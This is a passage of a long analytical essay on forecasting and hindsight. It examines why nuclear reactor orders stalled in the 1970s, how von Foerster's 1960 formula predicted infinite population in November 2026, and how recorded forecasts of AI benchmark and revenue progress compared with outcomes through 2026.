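More than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. A factory can make identical pumps or pressure vessels, but each building site has different ground, different workers and often revised drawings. Supervisors may also have to keep paying a crew while it waits for a part or an inspection.

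Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the heavy shell meant to keep in radioactive material after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of the rise. The soft costs don't show how much regulation is to blame, however. A new rule can raise the cost of supervision and rework without adding any components, but badly managed projects can also waste just as much labour when the rules stay the same.

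### Extending the early trend

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, estimated what the world lost when costs started to rise. Lang calculated how fast costs had fallen before about 1970 and assumed that countries would have kept adding reactors at the early pace until 2015. Lang then applied the early learning rates to this much larger capacity to estimate the cost in 2015. To estimate the deaths and emissions avoided, Lang assumed that the extra nuclear electricity would have replaced fossil fuels.

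In *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's*, Lang writes that nuclear power could cost about 10% of what it does now, and that the world could have avoided up to 10 million deaths and 164 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1980 and 2015. Coal smoke kills a great many people, so even a much smaller nuclear programme could have saved a lot of lives. However, Lang's figures depend on the early trends being real and able to last.

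Part of the early fall in cost probably came from building larger reactors. American utilities mostly ordered reactors of less than 100 megawatts before 1962, and reactors of around 600 megawatts in the mid-1960s. By an engineering rule of thumb, the cost of a plant rises with the 0.6 power of its capacity, so a sixfold increase in size cuts the cost per kilowatt by about half. At a learning rate of 23%, the same reduction would take 2.7 doublings. Builders couldn't have kept cutting costs this way for long, since two more sixfold increases would have required a reactor of more than 20,000 megawatts.

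The turnkey plants create another problem, because Lang puts the turning point in 1967, just after manufacturers had stopped selling plants below cost. If the American data record what utilities paid, the AEC's estimate implies that the true cost of the turnkey plants was 86% higher. Over five doublings, that correction would reduce a learning rate of 23% to about 13%. Lang also identified the turning point by finding where costs stopped falling, which nobody could have known at the time. A trend that ends at the lowest point usually looks steeper than one that ends a few years earlier or later.

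The forecasters of 1974 wrongly expected rapid building and rising demand to continue. Lang's calculation makes a similar assumption, that building would have continued without one disruption. Even without that disruption, slower growth in demand would have given utilities less reason to build so many reactors. Cheap nuclear power might have replaced coal instead of meeting new demand, but only if utilities had been willing to close working coal plants.

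A less ambitious counterfactual would keep costs level. American construction costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, so a plant at the old cost would be about 90% cheaper, even with no further learning. This overstates the saving if the starting point is a turnkey price. The comparison still separates the measured rise in costs from the unobservable savings that further learning might have brought.

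### The light-water reactor

The economist Robin Cowan argued in a 1990 article that the industry had settled on a design too early. According to Gielecki and Hewlett, engineers in the 1950s invested heavily in at least 19 reactor concepts, and it wasn't obvious which would be best for producing electricity. The US Navy had developed a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, to power submarines. The first full-scale American power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used a similar reactor. Light-water reactors now dominate the world market.

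Cowan treated this as lock-in. An early lead brings experience that makes a technology more attractive, so later buyers choose it even if another might have become better. Suppose two designs each start at a cost of 100. Design A gets 10% cheaper with every doubling and design B gets 20% cheaper. If the navy pays for four doublings of A, A will cost 66, and every new customer will prefer it to B at 100. B would cost 41 after four doublings, but no customer has a reason to pay for them.

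There is good evidence that military money gave the light-water reactor its lead. It is harder to show that another design would have done better, because engineers never got as much practice with the abandoned designs. Those designs can look better on paper than they were, because most of their faults, unlike the light-water reactor's, are not on record.

The cost studies are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of lock-in, in which the winning technology keeps getting cheaper. Light-water reactors often became more expensive but kept their lead. That lead probably depended at least as much on trained engineers, existing suppliers and regulators who knew the design as on cost.

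A different reactor would have faced many of the same problems with labour, interest and demand. Britain, for example, chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor for its second programme and ordered the first one, Dungeness B, in 1965, but the plant did not produce electricity until 1983. Cowan's argument is therefore better evidence that the choice of design was contingent than that the choice caused the stall.

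### What people knew before Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later accounts often treat the accident as the start of the industry's troubles. The IAEA's 2007 history says that expansion slowed considerably after Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. This is true of reactors entering service, as the number operating worldwide rose by 118 between 1980 and 1985, 53 in the next five years and 19 in the five after that.

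Orders had collapsed much earlier. In 1973, American utilities ordered 32 more reactors than they cancelled, but in 1975 and 1976 combined they cancelled nine more than they ordered. Worldwide orders fell from 52 in 1974 to nine in 1978. No American reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978 ever entered service. Because a reactor took up to ten years to license and build, capacity kept rising long after the feedback loop behind the orders had broken.

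Rising costs were visible too. Plants ordered in 1965 had cost about twice their original estimates, and those ordered in 1968 about three times. In 1972 some utilities in Florida and Iowa gave rising costs and delays as reasons to switch from nuclear power to coal. Officials had also lowered their expectations. According to a 1979 report from the GAO, the audit office of Congress, before the accident the government expected 340 GW by 2000, 60% below the bottom of the AEC's 1974 range.

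It was much less clear that the slump would last. Montgomery and Quirk wrote in January 1978 that the fall in orders might be an ordinary lull or a permanent decline, and they refused to predict which. Orders had fallen before, from 31 in 1967 to eight in 1969, and then recovered. In 1976, 134 American reactors were at some stage of licensing or construction, so a well-informed observer could still have expected growth to return.

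The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 made things worse for plants already under construction. The number of reactors being built in North America fell from 94 in 1980 to 38 in 1985, but the number in operation rose by only 27, so owners must have abandoned nearly thirty. Operators also had to shut some working plants to make changes required by new safety rules. The accident can reasonably explain part of the damage to the industry in the 1980s, but it came too late to explain the loss of orders in 1975.

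### Why orders stopped

Slower growth in electricity demand explains the timing best. After the 1973 oil crisis, higher prices and a recession caused an unprecedented slowdown. In 1974 utilities delayed 36% of the nuclear units under construction, and Montgomery and Quirk report that they chose most of these delays themselves. Orders for coal plants were still low in 1976, which suggests utilities had lost interest in large power stations of any kind.

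Borrowing also became more expensive. The interest rate on the safest corporate bonds rose from 5.5% in 1967 to 8.8% in 1975. This hurt nuclear plants more than coal plants, because the owners of nuclear plants had to borrow more and wait longer for revenue. Some state regulators also refused the price increases that utilities needed, which led a Georgia utility to delay two reactors in 1973.

General inflation and interest explain only part of the rise in cost. Montgomery and Quirk calculate that these alone would have made plants finished in 1976 about 60% more expensive than those finished in 1972. The actual increase was 136%. Causes specific to nuclear power therefore multiplied the cost by about 1.5 in four years.

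New rules were an important reason costs rose. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had to consider all the environmental effects of a plant before licensing it, and by October 1972 an estimated 48 plants had been delayed. The AEC estimated that safety and environmental changes required between 1971 and 1973 added $90 per kilowatt to the cost of a typical plant ordered in 1973. The $90, which excludes the cost of delay, is about 15% of the $583 per kilowatt that utilities in early 1975 expected such plants to cost.

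Opponents of nuclear power contributed less to rising costs at first. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 10.5 months for applications made in 1966 to 37.7 months for those made in 1970. For uncontested applications, it still rose from 8.7 to 28.3 months. The AEC had too few staff to handle the many applications it received, and manufacturers delivered pressure vessels late. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that these bottlenecks caused most of the cost increases before 1970, and that changes in licensing, many of them prompted by opponents, were the main cause afterwards.

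The bottlenecks are important because the boom itself produced them. More orders first raised costs by overloading suppliers, skilled workers and regulators, although they had been expected to lower costs through experience. Building at half the speed might have given engineers time to finish one plant and correct its mistakes before starting the next ten, though no utility or manufacturer had much reason to wait.

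Krymm and Charpentier blamed the fall in reactor orders after 1975 on human and political causes. They denied that economics could explain it, since oil had become so expensive. They neglected the fall in demand, but the French response to the same oil crisis supports part of their argument. France decided to build reactors quickly, and by 2006 it got 78% of its electricity from them. It kept building even as its costs rose, because the state was willing to pay.

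By 1975, nuclear power was almost certain to grow less than expected, because almost everyone had overestimated how much electricity the world would need. The near-total halt in American reactor orders was less certain, because it depended on high interest rates, changing rules and weak demand coinciding in an industry that had not yet finished its first large group of plants.

### China, South Korea and the new demand

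Nuclear construction costs do not always rise as a country gains experience building reactors. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that construction costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and stayed roughly level after that. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States.

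Liu and colleagues attribute most of China's cost reduction to domestic suppliers. China began with imported reactors, then made the simpler parts at home, and later the safety-critical ones. Some Chinese components cost half as much as imported ones. Stable rules helped, and state-owned companies could borrow cheaply and count on steady demand. South Korea followed a similar path and also reduced its costs.

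This is strong evidence against the claim that costs must rise. It gives less support to Lang's early learning rates. A country can replace an expensive import with a cheaper local part only once. China went from 11 reactors in 2007 to 58 in 2024, about 2.4 doublings. At a learning rate of 23%, costs would have fallen by nearly half over that period, but they hardly changed. Overnight costs exclude financing, so the figures leave out cheap state loans, one of China's largest advantages over a private American utility.

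Forecasters lost confidence in nuclear power after the stall, and some then predicted too little capacity. World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* reports that in 2000 the International Energy Agency projected 323 GW of world capacity for 2020, but the actual figure was about 390 GW. Forecasters have since become more optimistic. According to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*, the IAEA raised its projections for the fifth year running in 2025, and its high case for 2050 had risen about 25% since 2021, from 792 GW. Reaching roughly 990 GW from the 377 GW operating at the end of 2024 would take growth of 3.8% a year, which is far below the 16% of the 1974 forecast but much faster than the industry has grown since the 1980s.

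AI data centres have given American companies a new reason to buy nuclear power. Many of the early deals were for existing reactors. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, and in October 2025 Google made a similar agreement for a closed plant in Iowa. These deals show that weak demand was one cause of the stall and that it could be reversed. They provide no evidence about construction costs, because the reactors were built decades ago.

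The reactors now planned in the United States will be a better test of whether costs there had to rise in the 1970s. In October 2025 the US government announced a partnership with the owners of Westinghouse to build at least $80 billion worth of new reactors. In January 2026 Meta agreed to support projects by TerraPower and Oklo, neither of which had completed a commercial reactor. As in 1966, buyers are making commitments before builders have shown what a series of plants will cost. If the fifth or sixth plant of one design costs clearly less than the first, American costs rose in the 1970s for reasons that people could have changed. If costs rise again despite strong demand and a supportive government, the stall will look much harder to avoid in the United States, whatever China and South Korea achieved.

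## World population and the forecast of infinite growth in November 2026

Some scholars treat all of human history as one feedback loop. More people produce more ideas, better ideas let the same land support more people, and the larger population produces ideas faster. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, turned this into a formula under which the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the present population at about 8.3 billion.

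### The loop and the formula

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they can communicate and form "coalitions" against nature. More people might then mean better living conditions and faster growth. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, contrasts people with bacteria, which double at a fixed interval even in ideal conditions because they can't think of ways to improve their conditions.

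A little algebra shows why such a loop leads to infinity. Let A be the level of technology and N the number of people. Suppose everyone has the same small chance of improving technology by a given percentage. Then dA/dt = cNA, where c is a constant. If better technology always supports proportionally more people, N rises in proportion to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A². The returns exponent is 2, and growth is hyperbolic. If N stops rising, the exponent drops to 1 and growth is only exponential.

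Von Foerster and colleagues fitted their version to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The returns exponent came out at 2.01, and the formula was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Under this formula, the time the population needs to double is always about half the time left before doomsday. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that 17.

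The predicted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The formula matched the estimates to within about 7% on average. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Those margins assume that the formula stays true, which was in doubt. They also pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, which is correct if one counts years. But under the formula, the population doubles about five times between the year 1 and 1960, and infinitely many times in the next 67 years.

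### Where the formula failed

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates. The growth rates are yearly averages for the ten years before each date.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth in the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
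| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

Growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year. But the population had started above the curve, so the slowdown took about thirty years to bring it below. The population was still ahead of the formula at the halfway point in about 1994, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published the article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, and it appears in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. The title was accurate, but anyone who had compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen by then that the acceleration was over.

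The link from prosperity to population broke when people had fewer children even as technology kept improving and incomes kept rising. According to James (2026), in *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*, the average has since fallen to about 2.2, and the UN expects it to drop below the replacement rate, the level that keeps a population steady, around 2050. Fertility has probably fallen below that rate already, according to an analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). Even with fertility below replacement, the population would keep growing for some time because so many people are young.

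Growing wealth does not fully explain why people had fewer children. Fernández-Villaverde (2026) reports in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* that the recent decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. He blames modern life more broadly, which has made it easy to have no children and expensive to have a third. Governments also contributed, sometimes by force, most notably in China.

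Von Foerster and colleagues had described much the same outcome in 1960. They wrote that the average family would have to shrink to just over two children to hold the population steady. They thought this would be extraordinarily hard to arrange, and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families. Most of the world got close to that number without such taxes.

### Henry Adams and the year 2025

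The historian Henry Adams had made a similar forecast half a century earlier. Fisher and Severini recount that Adams began in 1904 with the doubling rate of coal output, derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, and then extended it to thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Adams believed that coal output had doubled every ten years since 1840. At that pace it would have grown almost 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025, but it grew roughly tenfold.

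Adams derived the date from a stranger calculation in a 1909 essay, which assumed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. If a mechanical phase ran for 300 years from 1600, an electrical phase would last about 17 years and a final one about four, which would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, the next two would last 20 years and four and a half, and the limit would come in about 2025. The result also depends on the unit of time. In months, the 300-year mechanical phase lasts 3,600, the square root of which is 60, so the electrical phase would last five years instead of 17.

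Adams and von Foerster arrived at nearly the same date by unrelated methods, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because Adams's first answer was 1921.

### Kremer, Roodman and the long run

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 article *Population Growth and Technological Change* gave the population loop a firmer basis. In its model, any gain in technology soon goes into feeding more people, as Malthus thought, so population is a rough measure of technology. Each person is equally likely to have a new idea, and everyone can use it. The population's growth rate should therefore be proportional to its size, and Kremer found that this was roughly true from prehistory until the 1960s. The model also allows for people having fewer children once incomes are high enough, but this had already happened by 1993.

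Kremer also tested the theory without a long series of ancient population estimates. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated several populations. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them. In 1500 Eurasia and Africa together had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania had simpler tools than mainland Australia, and on tiny Flinders Island the people had died out. This order matches the theory's prediction, but there are only five regions, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals worth domesticating.

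In 2020, David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, fitted a related model to estimates of the world's total economic output over the past 12,000 years. The model allowed for random shocks, so it gave a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests. Output growth has also slowed, however, from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in recent decades.

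Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in 2020 that the ancient data are too poor to show steady acceleration. The data might fit a few separate jumps just as well, such as the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, with fairly constant growth in between. If so, the loop between people and ideas may have had little to do with the jumps, and whatever set off Britain's industrialization, which is still disputed, need not happen again.

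Data on early world population are poor. Common estimates run from 170 million to 300 million people for the year 1, and from 425 million to 540 million for 1500. These ranges allow for average growth of between 0.02% and 0.08% a year over those fifteen centuries. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million for the year 1, well below the range of estimates, so its close fit partly depends on which estimates were in print in 1960.

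Defenders of steady acceleration reply that a hyperbolic process with random shocks would also look like a few jumps, particularly in such patchy records. They add that, unlike a list of jumps, the loop at least explains why growth sped up.

The first reply is stronger, because the two patterns would be hard to distinguish in the records. But it defends only the possibility that growth followed a smooth curve, and forecasting a date such as 2047 requires growth to have actually followed one.

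A history of separate jumps is compatible with fast future growth. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described past growth as a series of jumps, and estimated that another on the scale of the earlier ones would make the economy double every week or two. There have been too few jumps to predict when the next would come, or whether it would.

### Whether AI could restore the loop

Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that the slowdown in population growth interrupted the loop, and that AI may revive it by turning money into researchers. In the simple equation above, N would then count machines as well as people. A richer world could buy more machines, so N could again rise with A.

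The other half of the loop, the effect of researchers on technology, has also weakened. Bloom and colleagues, who found that each doubling in chips needed more researchers, also estimate that American research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s. Under dA/dt = cNA, the growth rate of technology should have risen 23-fold as well, but productivity growth has not risen. Restoring the growth of N would therefore not bring the exponent back to 2. Growth would accelerate only if the supply of machine researchers rose faster than new ideas became harder to find. Whether it would is the main dispute in models of AI improving AI.

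### Whether people could have foreseen the slowdown in 1960

Biology ruled out infinite growth from the start. The formula required the population to be growing by 14% a year in 2020. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so more than half of them would have had to give birth that year even if nobody died.

Von Foerster probably knew this. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him, calls it a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act. The record from the time is less clear. Science printed letters from critics, with replies, under the title *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961). In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) found that von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter before learning that the letter was a joke. Some readers took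 the theory at face value. In October 1961, less than a year after it was published, the physicist Colin Keay wrote about its "success" in a New Zealand newspaper.

It is harder to decide whether anyone could have expected growth to start slowing within a decade. Since the 1940s, demographers had described how birth rates tend to fall after death rates do as countries industrialize. In Japan, the average number of children per woman had fallen from about 4.5 in 1947 to about 2 in 1957. In September 1963, almost exactly when the growth rate peaked, Scientific American's *Population* predicted that "people acting in their own private interest" would reduce it.

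MacEachern also found a letter that a woman in Nova Scotia sent von Foerster in November 1960. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, the problem "would soon be regulated". Her forecast was good, but few letters from the public survive in von Foerster's files, and historians quote this one partly because she turned out to be right.

Forecasters in 1960 also had good reason to distrust predictions of a slowdown. When the world had 2.1 billion people, the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted an S-curve that levelled off at 2.6 billion some 160 years later, as Time's *Flattened Population* reported. Pearl sensibly included contraception and later marriage among his reasons, but the world passed 2.6 billion in the early 1950s. Time's *Getting Crowded Here* reported that the Population Reference Bureau expected about 5 billion people within 70 years, and the world got there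 in under 40. American birth rates had risen sharply after the Second World War, against most expectations. *The scientific revolution in demography* (Umpleby, 1990) contrasts demographers, who assumed stability, with natural scientists, who observed instability. The natural scientists had the better record for most of the twentieth century.

In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000, which was within 2% of the actual figure, whereas von Foerster's formula was about 12% too high. But the UN expected growth of about 2% a year until the end of the century, so it also failed to predict the slowdown.

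The peak in the growth rate was not obvious even after it had passed. Several years after the rate had begun to fall, the demographer Samuel Preston (1970) wrote in *World Population* that it could not be sustained for very long and that his profession was "virtually powerless" to reduce it. Frejka (1973), in *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population*, expected the population to level off at about 8.4 billion by 2100. The world has almost reached that number 74 years early and is still growing. A well-informed person in 1960 could have been nearly certain that growth would slow before 2026, and perhaps thought smaller families would probably be the reason. But they had no good way to tell whether the growth rate would peak in three years or thirty.

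## AI progress since 2020, compared with forecasts recorded in advance

Since 2021, hundreds of people have recorded numerical forecasts of AI progress, often with a range of uncertainty, and organizers have scored many of the forecasts. AI is an unusually good case for studying hindsight bias because researchers can check what these people expected without relying on memory. AI also fits the definition of a feedback loop, since better models have attracted customers and investors, whose money pays for larger computers and more research.

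### The early optimism and what people remember of it

A common argument for discounting AI forecasts is that researchers have overpromised before. In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many old forecasts to see what conclusions they justify. The most optimistic period ran from 1956 to 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

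Later writers have made early AI researchers look more foolish than they were. The most famous quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Marvin Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as ready to explore the Moon. The 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were much more cautious. Only 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022.

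AI funding fell when results disappointed. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that nobody had managed machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled its translation projects. Around 1973 the Lighthill report led Britain to stop funding AI research at all but two universities. But the researcher Nils Nilsson counted 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because companies were buying expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. That boom collapsed in the late 1980s.

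This history gives only weak support for discounting newer forecasts. Muehlhauser found that few experts after 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. That leaves roughly one clear case of experts expecting human-level AI much too soon. Muehlhauser guesses that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism would have persuaded him to doubt the optimism at the time, but admits that he can't be confident of it.

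### The MATH forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of AI scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests, and the best AI system could then solve 6.9% of them. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and 52% by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%. The forecasters had expected the odds of a correct answer to double, but they rose almost 14-fold.

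Google announced that result on the day the forecast came due. If it had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have counted as too optimistic. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge, where they expected 57.1% and the score was 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether AI could recognize images altered to fool it.

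Some forecasters learned more from the miss than others. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round, including his own forecasts from July 2022. By June 2023, the top score on MATH was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the top score on MMLU was 86.4%, somewhat above it. The crowd forecasts on the site Metaculus were a little more accurate than his. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5%, and the result fell far outside its forecast range.

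Steinhardt also changed his mind about AI researchers. In 2022 he thought they underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did, but he based that on hallway conversations. When researchers had to write down probabilities, they did better than the professionals.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI progress that later occurred, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

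| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same wave of better language models produced all four results, so they were far from independent. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. However closely the results were linked, the chance of all four could not be higher than the lowest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The experts' forecasts may therefore have given the combined outcome a chance of about 1 in 12, which would make it a bad miss but not an astonishing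 one.

Forecasters in the same tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions that had been resolved, individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

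Even within AI, forecasts have missed in both directions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked 69 forecasts from a contest that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 and found no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of papers published. Some of these measures had little to do with AI; one counted supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also came due before GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 or very soon after.

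### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people who made forecasts around the start of 2025. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions by himself and others in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the results most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The table combines figures from both sources.

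| Measure and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
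| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% a year early |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd was more optimistic than most people on the same forecasting panel. He expected FrontierMath scores to rise from 32% at the end of 2026 to 97% in 2030. Instead, they rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months.

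The survey had been almost exactly right about FrontierMath for the end of 2025, although its participants answered more than half a year before Todd made his lower forecast for 2026. They were an unusual group, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their timing also helped, because many answered after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, those who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was already below o3's score, so the survey would have been another large underestimate if it had closed a few weeks earlier.

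Even this group expected only about half the actual revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasts were furthest off on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. According to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict such progress, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy" in 2025.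 Most of the surveyed researchers would probably have agreed with Marcus, though he is easy to mock for it now.

The people critics most often accuse of hype overestimated progress, but not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI rapidly surpassing people during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found measured progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75%, a pace at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.

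Scoring forecasts before they come due exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated progress. In October 2026, the FrontierMath forecast of 32% by December was already certain to be too low, but a forecast that looked too high could still come true. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may do so. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives another example. In August it checked ten predictions for the year, including an 80% chance that AI would not play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old. That prediction had probably failed already, because Anthropic's Claude Fable finished a *Pokémon* game in about 50 hours in June. If no AI had managed it, the prediction couldn't have been counted as correct until December. Early scoring can't explain the FrontierMath result, however, because a score of 94% will still be far above 32% in December.

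### Whether scaling had to work

Many accounts of this period credit scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text, L, fell with the computing power used to train it, C, roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore cut the error by about 11%. The pattern had held over a huge range, but Kaplan and colleagues expected it to level off eventually. The formula also does not predict which abilities a model will gain as its error falls.

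People at the time disagreed about what this meant. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that making such models larger might be enough to produce general intelligence, and complained that most researchers did not take the idea seriously. In March 2022 Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that the scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law had. A few months later, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on language. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field, though respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. The survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in the field could see what was coming, although a researcher could reject such a strong statement and still expect a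 lot of progress.

Later accounts can make AI progress seem more obvious than it was at the time. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* says that the "ChatGPT moment", when people who had not followed AI suddenly saw how far it had come, "seems obvious with hindsight". Its author suspects hindsight bias, and concludes only that the moment became foreseeable as a possibility somewhere between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. One commenter replied that they had always expected companies to keep releasing more capable AI for profit, and cited their own publications from 2015 and 2018 as proof. They conceded that their old scenario had lacked some important details, and that they could no longer find the online comments in which they remembered making the point.

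A direct test of hindsight bias would question the same people before and after an event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* comes close, since its panel answered a question in 2026 about AI's effect on society by 2040 that members had first answered in summer 2025. Comparing the answers shows how far members changed their minds, but to measure hindsight bias, the organizers would also need to ask them what they remember having answered, as Fischhoff and Beyth did after Nixon's trips.

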